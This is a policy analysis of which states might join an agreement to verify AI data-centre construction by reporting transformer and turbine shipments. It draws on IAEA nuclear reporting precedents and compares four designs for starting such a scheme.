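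Domestic politics could change whether the United States joins. AGSI notes that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and one of their members, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Trump has two years left in office. The United States is very unlikely to sign before 2029. The chance that it signs within five years of a text being ready is perhaps 15 per cent.

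China would lose little by reporting its exports, because the reports would name its customers' sites and reveal almost nothing about its own. Beijing could also present itself as the more cooperative of the two powers. The chance that it would accept export reports alone, if the United States did the same, is about even. Reports on domestic deliveries, followed by visits, could expose both its AI facilities and its power grid, so the chance that it would accept the full exchange is lower, perhaps 20 per cent. If an AI agreement needs both powers, it can be no more likely than acceptance by the less willing one, so its chance is at most 15 per cent on these guesses.

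### Germany, Japan, South Korea and Italy

The four main allied suppliers are the easiest to recruit. All signed the Paris declaration in February 2025, and all have nuclear protocols in force. The European Union, speaking for Germany and Italy among others, told the Board in June 2026 that it wants every state to have a protocol. At the same meeting, Japan described itself as a model state for safeguards and said it organises the "AP Friends Group", which encourages other states to adopt one. Both statements were about nuclear inspections, and the judgement for all four states rests more on that record and on their trade than on anything they have said about limiting AI.

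Japan's record is encouraging. Like Germany, it resisted parts of the reporting scheme in the 1990s and helped to weaken the protocol, but both countries now press others to accept it. A government's first reaction to sharing equipment data may therefore be a poor guide to its position ten years later.

Exporting states such as Japan, Germany and South Korea have little interest in hiding anything. A Japanese turbine maker would have to report its delivery addresses, but Japan is unlikely to have a secret AI facility. Their firms could lose sales to competitors, though. If China stayed out, a customer who valued privacy could buy a Chinese transformer, and German and Korean firms would raise this with their governments. The threat is weak today because order books are full until the end of the decade, but it would become strong if demand fell.

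Germany and Italy would probably act together, because the European Union would want to negotiate for all its members. It would also want to leave out shipments between member states, as it did in its nuclear protocol.

South Korea is the least certain of the four. Its government would probably follow the United States, because American customers matter most to Korean manufacturers. But it would also worry about giving an international body the addresses of its own substations with North Korea next door.

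The United States' decision matters for all of them. If it joined, Germany would have about an 85 per cent chance of joining. If it refused, Germany's chance might be 40 per cent, because German ministers would be reluctant to limit their own industry for an agreement without the main AI power. Since the United States has only a 15 per cent chance of joining, Germany's overall chance is about 47 per cent. Italy's is the same, Japan's is slightly lower, and South Korea's is perhaps one in three.

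### The Gulf states and India

The Gulf states import most of their electrical equipment, so an exchange of export data would reveal more of their purchases than almost any other state's. That may not trouble the United Arab Emirates. It has an Additional Protocol in force for its nuclear program, and it promised in its 2009 deal with the United States not to enrich uranium. It is also building AI facilities openly. In May 2025 the Emirates and the United States announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, with the power capacity of about 17 of the 300 MW sites used as an example here.

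The Emirates also have a commercial reason to be open. Their data centres need American chips, and the November 2026 curbs show that Washington cares about who rents computing power overseas. Matching export and import reports would help the Emirates show that they had no second, unannounced site. They would probably join if the United States asked them to, but would have little reason to volunteer if it stayed out.

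Saudi Arabia would bargain harder. It has just obtained a nuclear deal without the Additional Protocol by waiting until an American government wanted the contract more than the inspections, and it could reasonably expect the same to happen with data centres. The best comparison is the text it accepted for its reactors, which allows inspectors to visit declared sites at short notice but nowhere else. Under similar terms in an AI agreement, Saudi Arabia would declare its facility correctly and accept regular visits there, but inspectors could not investigate unexplained transformers in an industrial park.

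War gives all the Gulf states a more immediate reason for caution. Grossi told the IAEA Board in June that a drone strike on 17 May had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear power plant in the Emirates, which then needed backup diesel generators (IAEA, 2026). *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026) reports that Bahrain and Kuwait were defending themselves against further aerial attacks in November. Officials in these countries will know that an enemy could use a file of transformer addresses to choose targets.

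India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-hosted the 2025 Paris AI summit and called there for a collective effort on AI governance and standards. But India has stayed outside the NPT for more than fifty years because it regards the treaty as discriminatory, and it negotiated its own, narrower version of the Additional Protocol. It would probably object to any AI agreement that gave the United States and China special terms.

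India has a moderate interest in hiding equipment. It makes many of its own transformers, buys turbines from foreign firms or their local partners, and wants a larger AI industry. Indian officials might see a limit set at today's frontier as a way of keeping India behind. The chance that India would join on equal terms is perhaps 35 per cent. If the two leading powers had exemptions, India would almost certainly refuse or ask for the same exemptions.

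### Russia and Israel

Russia has said little that indicates whether it would join. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin adopted a joint declaration in Shenzhen in November 2026. Realitatea lists the declaration's subjects as strategic stability, international security, oil products and reform of the United Nations, with no mention of AI. Putin attended the summit, but Trump and Xi discussed AI with each other, which suggests that neither considers Russia essential to an agreement.

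Russia would have good reason to hide its purchases. Western sanctions restrict its access to turbines and chips, so much of what it imports arrives through intermediaries that would not want their deliveries reported. In 2017 the German company Siemens found that gas turbines, a kind of equipment on the proposed list, were in Crimea, where EU sanctions forbade them. Siemens had supplied them for a power station in southern Russia. The delivery address was correct when the turbines were shipped, so an export report would have listed it, and only an on-site check would have shown that they had moved.

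Russia might still sign if the United States and China did, to keep its status as their equal. It would probably ask for a text like the Additional Protocols of the nuclear-weapon states. It is very unlikely to accept visits to military sites.

Israel has never joined the NPT, neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and accepts inspections only at specific facilities. Every September, its neighbours use the IAEA's General Conference to press for inspections of all its nuclear activities. Israel would expect them to make the same argument at an AI verification body.

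Israel has a strong AI industry and armed forces that use AI heavily, and it is small enough that a list of its large substations would be a serious secret. An exchange would give it some assurance about its neighbours, but its intelligence services probably think they can get that without one. Israel is therefore very unlikely to accept visits. It might agree to report its own exports if the United States asked, and it would give up little by doing so because it is not a major maker of the listed equipment.

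### The main objections, and how far they can be met

Governments that refuse will probably cite sovereignty first. The NPT states have already accepted that argument in the nuclear case. Hiroshima for Peace quotes a draft conference document according to which "it is the sovereign decision of any State to conclude an additional protocol". But an export report covers goods leaving the reporting state's own territory, so Germany does not need Egypt's permission to report what German firms sold. This is a good answer for reports, but not for visits, where foreign inspectors enter a state that would rather keep them out. The strongest reply for visits is only that the state agreed to them in advance and could have declined.

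Objections about military sites are harder to meet, especially after recent events. Iran refused inspectors access to its nuclear facilities after Israel and the United States attacked it in June 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that Iran said the Agency would pass secret information to the attackers. The evidence cited here doesn't prove that accusation, but other governments will have noticed that a country under inspection was bombed, whatever they think of Iran. JNS reports that in November 2026 Iran still refused to let inspections resume until the American military threat ended.

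Restricting what inspectors see and leaving most addresses with the manufacturers would reassure a state that fears embarrassment or espionage, but not one that expects an air strike, because that state needs to hide where its facilities are. Exempting military sites would remove this objection, but the data exchange would lose most of its value.

Trade secrets are the easiest of the four problems to manage. A report contains nothing about how the equipment works, and customs services and shipping firms already have most of the details. American nuclear exporters have reported similar details for years. If only the verification body reads the reports, a competitor could benefit only from a leak. Companies will still complain, because they would bear the risk of that leak and receive nothing in return. A government could respond by making the verification body liable for losses, though the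 other parties might be hard to persuade to pay.

The strongest objection is that the burden would be unequal. On the assumptions used earlier, export reports would cover about three-quarters of the listed equipment at a Gulf site and around a tenth or less at a Chinese one. The reports would expose a poor country that imports everything, but a country with its own factories could hide almost anything. Brazil and Egypt already refuse the nuclear protocol because it leaves the strongest states, or a particular neighbour, under lighter rules, and they would have a better case against this agreement.

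The best reply is to base each state's duties on whether it makes the equipment. States with their own transformer and turbine factories would report domestic deliveries, or at least open their factory records to random checks, and states without factories would only have to confirm imports. Most of the extra work would then fall on China, the United States and a few others, as it should. But this is the version China is least likely to accept, so the terms that would bring in Brazil, Egypt and India may drive out China, one of the two states the agreement needs most.

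The nuclear record gives little support for the idea that refusal will look suspicious enough to push states to join, as some people hope. With 146 protocols in force, the absence of Brazil and Egypt is easy to notice, yet both continue to trade and build reactors normally.

### Likely stances

In the table, "likely" means that the state has a more than 60 per cent chance of joining the full exchange, including visits, within five years of a text being ready. "Possible" means 30 to 60 per cent, "unlikely" 10 to 30 and "very unlikely" less than 10. All the grades are inferences, and someone with the same evidence could reasonably put most of them one step higher or lower.

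| State | Likely stance | Main reason | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Unlikely, and very unlikely before 2029 | Opposes international control, and would be more exposed than China | A serious AI accident, a new president, or Chinese reports on domestic deliveries |
| China | Unlikely for the full exchange, possible for export reports alone | Export reports reveal little about its own sites, but visits would reveal a lot | American acceptance of the same visits, or relief from chip controls |
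| Germany and Italy | Possible, and likely if the United States joins | Support for inspections and little to hide | Loss of sales to makers outside the exchange |
| Japan | Possible, and likely if the United States joins | Promotes the nuclear protocol, but cares about commercial secrets | Strict rules on confidentiality, or an American refusal |
| South Korea | Possible, and likely if the United States joins | Large exports to America, but a hostile neighbour | Protection for addresses on its own grid |
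| United Arab Emirates | Possible, and likely if the United States asks | Needs American chips and builds openly | An end to attacks on its power supply, or easier access to Chinese chips |
| Saudi Arabia | Unlikely, though it might accept visits to declared sites | Obtained a nuclear deal without the protocol | Suppliers that all insist on the same terms |
| India | Possible | Wants equal rules and a larger AI industry | Special terms for the United States and China, which would lead it to refuse |
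| Brazil and Egypt | Unlikely | Object to lighter rules for other states | The same duties for the strongest states and, for Egypt, for Israel |
| Russia | Very unlikely | Buys through intermediaries because of sanctions | Relief from sanctions, with the United States and China both inside |
| Israel | Very unlikely | Military secrecy and distrust of international bodies | American security guarantees and visits to its neighbours first |
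| Iran | Very unlikely | Believes that inspectors' information reaches its attackers | A lasting settlement with the United States and Israel |

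## Starting without the states that refuse

An exchange of equipment data loses less information when a buyer refuses to join than when a supplier does. If South Korea joins and Egypt refuses, the verification body still gets addresses in Egypt from Korean export reports, though it can't send inspectors there. If Egypt joins and South Korea refuses, the body depends on Egypt's own import reports, and a government hiding a site would leave that site's transformers out of them.

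| | Buyer inside | Buyer outside |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier inside | Export and import reports, facility declaration, visits | Export report with an address, satellite images |
| Supplier outside | Whatever the buyer chooses to report | Customs totals and satellite images |

States' shares of the trade also differ. Saudi Arabia, one of the largest importers of big transformers, bought about 4 per cent of those traded in 2023, and its suppliers could still report all of them if it refused. China sold about 24 per cent, and if it refused, there would be no export reports for those transformers.

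A state outside the AI agreement breaks no promise by building an AI facility, so the reports can't show wrongdoing by that state, but they can show the parties roughly how much computing capacity is being added outside the agreement. The parties would want to know this before deciding whether to keep limiting their own capacity. The reports could also help to find a member with a hidden site in a non-member's territory.

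### How nuclear reporting began as a voluntary scheme

In January 1992 the IAEA's secretariat, its permanent staff, proposed that states report their trade in sensitive nuclear equipment and that inspectors check the reports. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, inspectors would have confirmed that each item had reached a declared plant, had been installed there, and was still being used as declared. The secretariat recognised that this needed new legal authority and asked the Board to have a protocol drafted.

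The Director General, Hans Blix, backed down within weeks and asked the Board to extend the reporting to all states, including those with nuclear weapons, and to put off any decision on verification. Many states without nuclear weapons welcomed the wider reporting, and Britain and the United States accepted it. Few states defended verification. Canada worried about its cost and effectiveness, while France wanted some checks on equipment during routine inspections.

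The secretariat's second proposal, in May 1992, covered exports and imports everywhere but had no routine verification. Inspectors would act only when the reports disagreed, and only in states with comprehensive safeguards. The Board still would not endorse a universal duty, so willing states agreed to report voluntarily in the meantime. The third version, in January 1993, also dropped the request for equipment import reports. The Board accepted it in February. China, Mexico and Algeria disliked the words "universal reporting system" for a voluntary arrangement, and the Board settled on "scheme".

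Some governments began quickly. In June 1993, a British minister told Parliament that his department would report every quarter on licensed equipment exports to countries outside the European Community (Hansard, 1993). China joined in July, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2005). The IAEA had promised to protect the data as carefully as information it received under a safeguards agreement.

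According to the Agency's safeguards report for 2022, 35 states and the European Union had committed to the voluntary reporting scheme, but few had submitted reports. Goodman and Stern think this was because compulsory reports under the Additional Protocol had replaced the voluntary ones. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many states reported before 1997, when the Agency had only the voluntary scheme. Blix complained in 1997 that not all states took part.

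Even so, the scheme is a reason to start voluntarily. The Board decided on it 13 months after the first proposal, and the compulsory text took another four years. An AI agreement may not have that long, because better chips and algorithms keep shrinking the sites that equipment reports are meant to help find.

But negotiators should be careful about what they leave out at the start. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the limits agreed in 1993 passed into the Additional Protocol with few changes. Routine import reports, for example, never came back after the third draft. A voluntary scheme for transformers should therefore ask for import reports from the first day, even if only three governments supply them.

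A voluntary list can also be easier to change than a treaty's. In 1993 the United States suggested that updates take effect automatically unless a government objected within six months. The Board chose to keep the decision itself, and has amended the list only twice, in 1994 and 1996. Goodman and Stern now suggest reviving the scheme with an up-to-date list, as a step towards updating Annex II. An AI scheme could adopt the rule the United States proposed while it has few members and none of them has much to lose yet.

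### The notices that began in 1974

The nuclear-weapon states had been notifying the Agency of their nuclear exports long before Iraq's programme came to light. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wrote to the Agency on 10 July 1974, offering information on their exports and imports of nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*. France followed in 1984 and China in 1991. None of them needed a new treaty, and the United States and the Soviet Union took part despite being the main opponents in the Cold War.

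In a letter reproduced in the IAEA's *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* (1991), China promised to notify the agency of exports of nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons, normally at least ten days ahead. Each notice would name the firm preparing the material, the buyer and, if a second country would process the material and send it on, the final user. China would confirm the actual quantity and date promptly after shipment. France had offered the same terms in the IAEA's *Notification à l'Agence d'exportations et d'importations de matières nucléaires* (1984).

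The Agency could then match these notices with the importers' reports. Goodman and Stern add that all five states later made the commitment legally binding. In an AI agreement, the rule about final users would suit cooling units that one country ships to a second country for mounting in server racks bound for a third country.

The notices had a high threshold of one effective kilogram, a unit that weights nuclear material by its usefulness for weapons. One effective kilogram equals a kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. In 1991 Iran imported 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds, apparently from China. This was less than a fifth of an effective kilogram, so China could have left the shipment out even if its notices had begun in time. In 1993 China committed to reporting all its exports of nuclear material, whatever the amount.

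A threshold also gives buyers a reason to split their orders. America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, tells exporters to add together the shipments they expect to make to the same country within 90 days. If the total exceeds one effective kilogram, they must give notice of each shipment. A buyer could still stay below the limit by using two suppliers, which is another reason to report every transformer above 10 MVA.

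The five could easily agree because the notices mostly concerned what other countries were receiving. They revealed nothing about domestic sales, such as uranium that an American mine sold to an American weapons plant. The 1974 letters are therefore a good precedent for rivals reporting on third countries, but a poor one for reporting on themselves.

### What India agreed to report

India's protocol is even more clearly about other countries. The IAEA's *The Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements and of Additional Protocols* (2009) contains the draft sent to the Board in February 2009. India reports exports of Annex II equipment in the same detail and by the same quarterly deadlines as other states with an Additional Protocol.

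By 15 May each year, India also reports its exports of uranium and thorium that are not yet pure enough for fuel or enrichment. It must report uranium exports of ten tonnes, as well as smaller shipments to one state that total more than ten tonnes in a year. The threshold for thorium is 20 tonnes.

The text leaves out everything that would help the Agency look for undeclared activities in India, including complementary access, import confirmations and declarations of domestic manufacture. Article 1.b bars the protocol from interfering with what India does for its own purposes outside its safeguards agreement. India must answer the Agency's questions about an export only as far as the answers matter for safeguards in a state that has accepted them on all its nuclear activities, so it could refuse questions about equipment shipped to Israel or Pakistan.

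If India signed a similar agreement for electrical transformers, it would report its factories' exports but not its own data centres. That would still be better than a refusal, because the reports would show which foreign sites had Indian equipment. However, a government could misleadingly cite its membership as proof that it had nothing hidden at home. The verification body should publish which duties each member has accepted, so that nobody confuses a state that only reports exports with one that admits inspectors.

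### The protocol as a condition of nuclear supply

In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let its members trade with India if India concluded an Additional Protocol and kept to its moratorium on nuclear tests, according to Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear Related Items and Technologies*. This gave India a strong reason to sign a protocol, and it has since imported uranium from five countries. But the protocol it signed would not help to find an undeclared plant in India.

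For most other buyers, suppliers have required the protocol only for the most sensitive sales. In the early 2010s the group agreed that members should transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology only to a state with a protocol in force or, for the time being, a regional arrangement like Brazil and Argentina's. The text in EDAM (2012) also sets requirements for the buyer's conduct. For example, the Board must not still be considering an Agency report that the buyer has breached its safeguards agreement.

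Two coalitions of states without nuclear weapons want to extend the Additional Protocol requirement to all new nuclear supply. The Non-Aligned Movement, made up mostly of developing countries, argues that a state with comprehensive safeguards should face no extra restrictions. Some Japanese and American cooperation agreements require the protocol, but the American deal with Saudi Arabia shows that a supplier can drop the requirement when it wants the contract.

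Suppliers have also disagreed about who deserves an exception. In 2010 China agreed to sell Pakistan two power reactors, although Pakistan has not accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China said the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules did not apply because talks on the sale had begun before it joined the group in 2004. Critics doubt that this exemption covers the two reactors at Karachi, because China's earlier exempted sales were all for another site.

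Pakistan's purchases also suggest how buyers behave when some suppliers refuse them. According to Hiroshima for Global Peace, the American think tank C4ADS studied the 33 leading suppliers of companies known to buy for Pakistan's nuclear programme and found 34 per cent of them in mainland China, 18 per cent in Hong Kong and 9 per cent in the United Arab Emirates. C4ADS concluded that Pakistani firms were more likely to buy through transit hubs, while Indian firms more often bought directly from countries in the group. Pakistan's close relations with China probably explain part of the pattern.

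A 110 MVA transformer is harder to move through a trading company than a box of valves, but a dealer could still buy one in a member state and resell it. A condition of supply would need to ban resale without the first supplier's consent, as China already does for its own nuclear exports.

### Four designs for an AI agreement

The precedents suggest four ways to begin. In a **voluntary scheme**, each government promises the verification body in writing that it will report its exports, as governments did with the IAEA in 1993. South Korea, Mexico, Türkiye and Germany, the largest exporters of big transformers after China, together account for about a quarter of world trade in them. If every exporter except China volunteered, the scheme would cover 76 per cent. Both figures are upper limits, since some governments would promise to report and then fail to do so.

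States that volunteer to report their exports would have little reason to lie, because most of the sites in their reports belong to someone else. A government might lie if its own companies were building a secret site abroad. Any volunteer could also leave the arrangement, and a manufacturer that lost an order to a competitor whose exports weren't reported would ask its government to leave.

A **group of supplier states** would cover the same trade but make the reports compulsory, with a common list and deadlines. Nuclear suppliers took a first step toward this in August 1974, when eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, sent the IAEA letters on the same day about their export commitments under the NPT. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) reproduces the letters. A shared rule weakens the complaint about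 lost orders because a Korean firm knows that its German and Japanese competitors have to report too, but the rule doesn't address competition from Chinese firms.

Buyers may resent a group they did not choose. In 1992, when the United States proposed using the nuclear suppliers' lists, Mexico called this "tantamount to endorsing the guidelines of a small group of countries". Mexico later joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It now exports more large transformers than almost any other country, so this time it should help write the rules.

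In a **reciprocal US-China exchange**, the two governments would report to each other or to a common body. If they reported only exports, the exchange would cover about 24 per cent of the trade in large transformers, nearly all of that share from China, and turbines from American factories. It would reveal a fair amount about sites in the Gulf but little about sites in the US or China.

To learn about each other's sites, the United States and China would have to report imports and domestic deliveries as well as exports. Assuming a price of $2 million a unit, which is a guess, the United States would report about 1,200 large transformers a year and China about 7,000. Coverage would be almost complete on paper, but each government would be reporting on itself, and these two have more to hide than any other. Without export reports from South Korea and Mexico, which would be outside the agreement,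 China could check American import reports only against customs totals.

Finally, suppliers could make **membership a condition of buying** listed equipment. Of the four designs, only this one gives a reluctant buyer a direct reason to join. It also gives exporters the strongest reason to leave, because they lose any sales to states outside the agreement. Buyers would also press for membership with few obligations, like India's.

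| Design | Trade in large transformers covered | Reason to cheat or leave | If one large supplier stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary scheme | About 25%, or up to 76% without China | Little reason to cheat, but leaving is free | China's 24% is missing, and so are any orders that move there |
| Supplier group | The same, with fewer missing reports | Firms want to leave if they lose orders | The same, with growing pressure on members |
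| US-China exchange | 24% of exports, or nearly all new units in both countries with the fuller reports | Strong for both, and one departure ends it | Without the US or China it fails. Without South Korea, American imports are harder to check |
| Condition of buying | Up to 76% without China, then falling | Exporters lose sales, and buyers want exemptions | The outsider takes the orders that members refuse |

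The United States is the most important supplier of gas turbines. GE Vernova holds a little over half of the three largest makers' combined order backlog. If China joined and the United States did not, the reports would cover a buyer's Chinese transformers but not its turbines from American factories.

### When refused buyers turn to China

A state outside the agreement might import $267 million of large transformers a year, as Saudi Arabia did in 2023. At $2 million each, that is about 134 transformers. If every supplier except China has joined, and the state buys from each exporter in proportion to that exporter's share of world trade, 102 of the transformers come from members and 32 from China.

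If the members sell to the buyer and report the sales, the verification body learns where 102 of the 134 transformers went. If they refuse to sell, the buyer has to find those 102 elsewhere, and China is the obvious source. The extra orders would be worth about $204 million, or 13 per cent of China's exports of large transformers in 2023. China's exports of transformers of all sizes grew by 36 per cent in 2025, so its factories could probably supply them within a year or two. The verification body would then receive no export reports on any of the 134.

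In this case, the condition would make the members lose $204 million a year in sales, along with the information the exchange was meant to provide. The buyer would face some delay. Chinese customs totals would show that its purchases had roughly quadrupled, but they would not include any addresses.

The condition would be more effective if many buyers refused to join at the same time, because Chinese factories have limited room to expand. Suppose buyers of a fifth of the members' exports, about $1 billion a year, stayed out. To replace those sales, China would have to export 65 per cent more than it did in 2023, and customers would wait longer. Some of the buyers who stayed out might then join. If they all bought from China instead, the share of world trade covered by the reports would fall from 76 to 61 per cent.

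Selling to outsiders and reporting the sales would not fully solve the problem either. A buyer with one secret site could order that site's four transformers from China and everything else from members. At $10 million each, the transformers would add $40 million to China's recorded sales to that country. A careful analyst might notice, but an increase of that size would prove little, since the Emirates' imports of large transformers rose by $107 million in 2023 alone. The members' reports would still help find sites whose owners had not taken this precaution.

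A narrower condition of sale might work better than requiring full membership. Just as nuclear suppliers ask for an assurance about safeguards, a transformer maker could require every buyer, whether or not its government had joined, to say where the transformer will be used and let the maker's engineers confirm the installation. An honest grid company would lose almost nothing by agreeing, so fewer orders would move to China.

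Turbine makers could go further because their customers need spare parts and servicing for many years. If the engineers found that a turbine had been moved, the maker could withhold both. Transformers need much less servicing, so a similar threat from a transformer maker would be weak.

The most practical start is probably for South Korea, Mexico, Germany, Türkiye and Japan to send identical letters promising to report exports of the same listed equipment from the same date. They could also promise to report imports, and the commitments could run for a fixed trial period. Sweden suggested one year for the nuclear scheme in 1993, and Egypt suggested two. Two years would be better for transformers, since one year might cover only part of a site's deliveries.

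China could join such a scheme without admitting inspectors. It took a similar route with nuclear exports: it began giving notice of nuclear material exports in 1991, began reporting voluntarily on equipment in 1993, and brought its Additional Protocol into force in 2002. Until China joins, the participating states should keep selling to buyers outside the agreement and report those sales.
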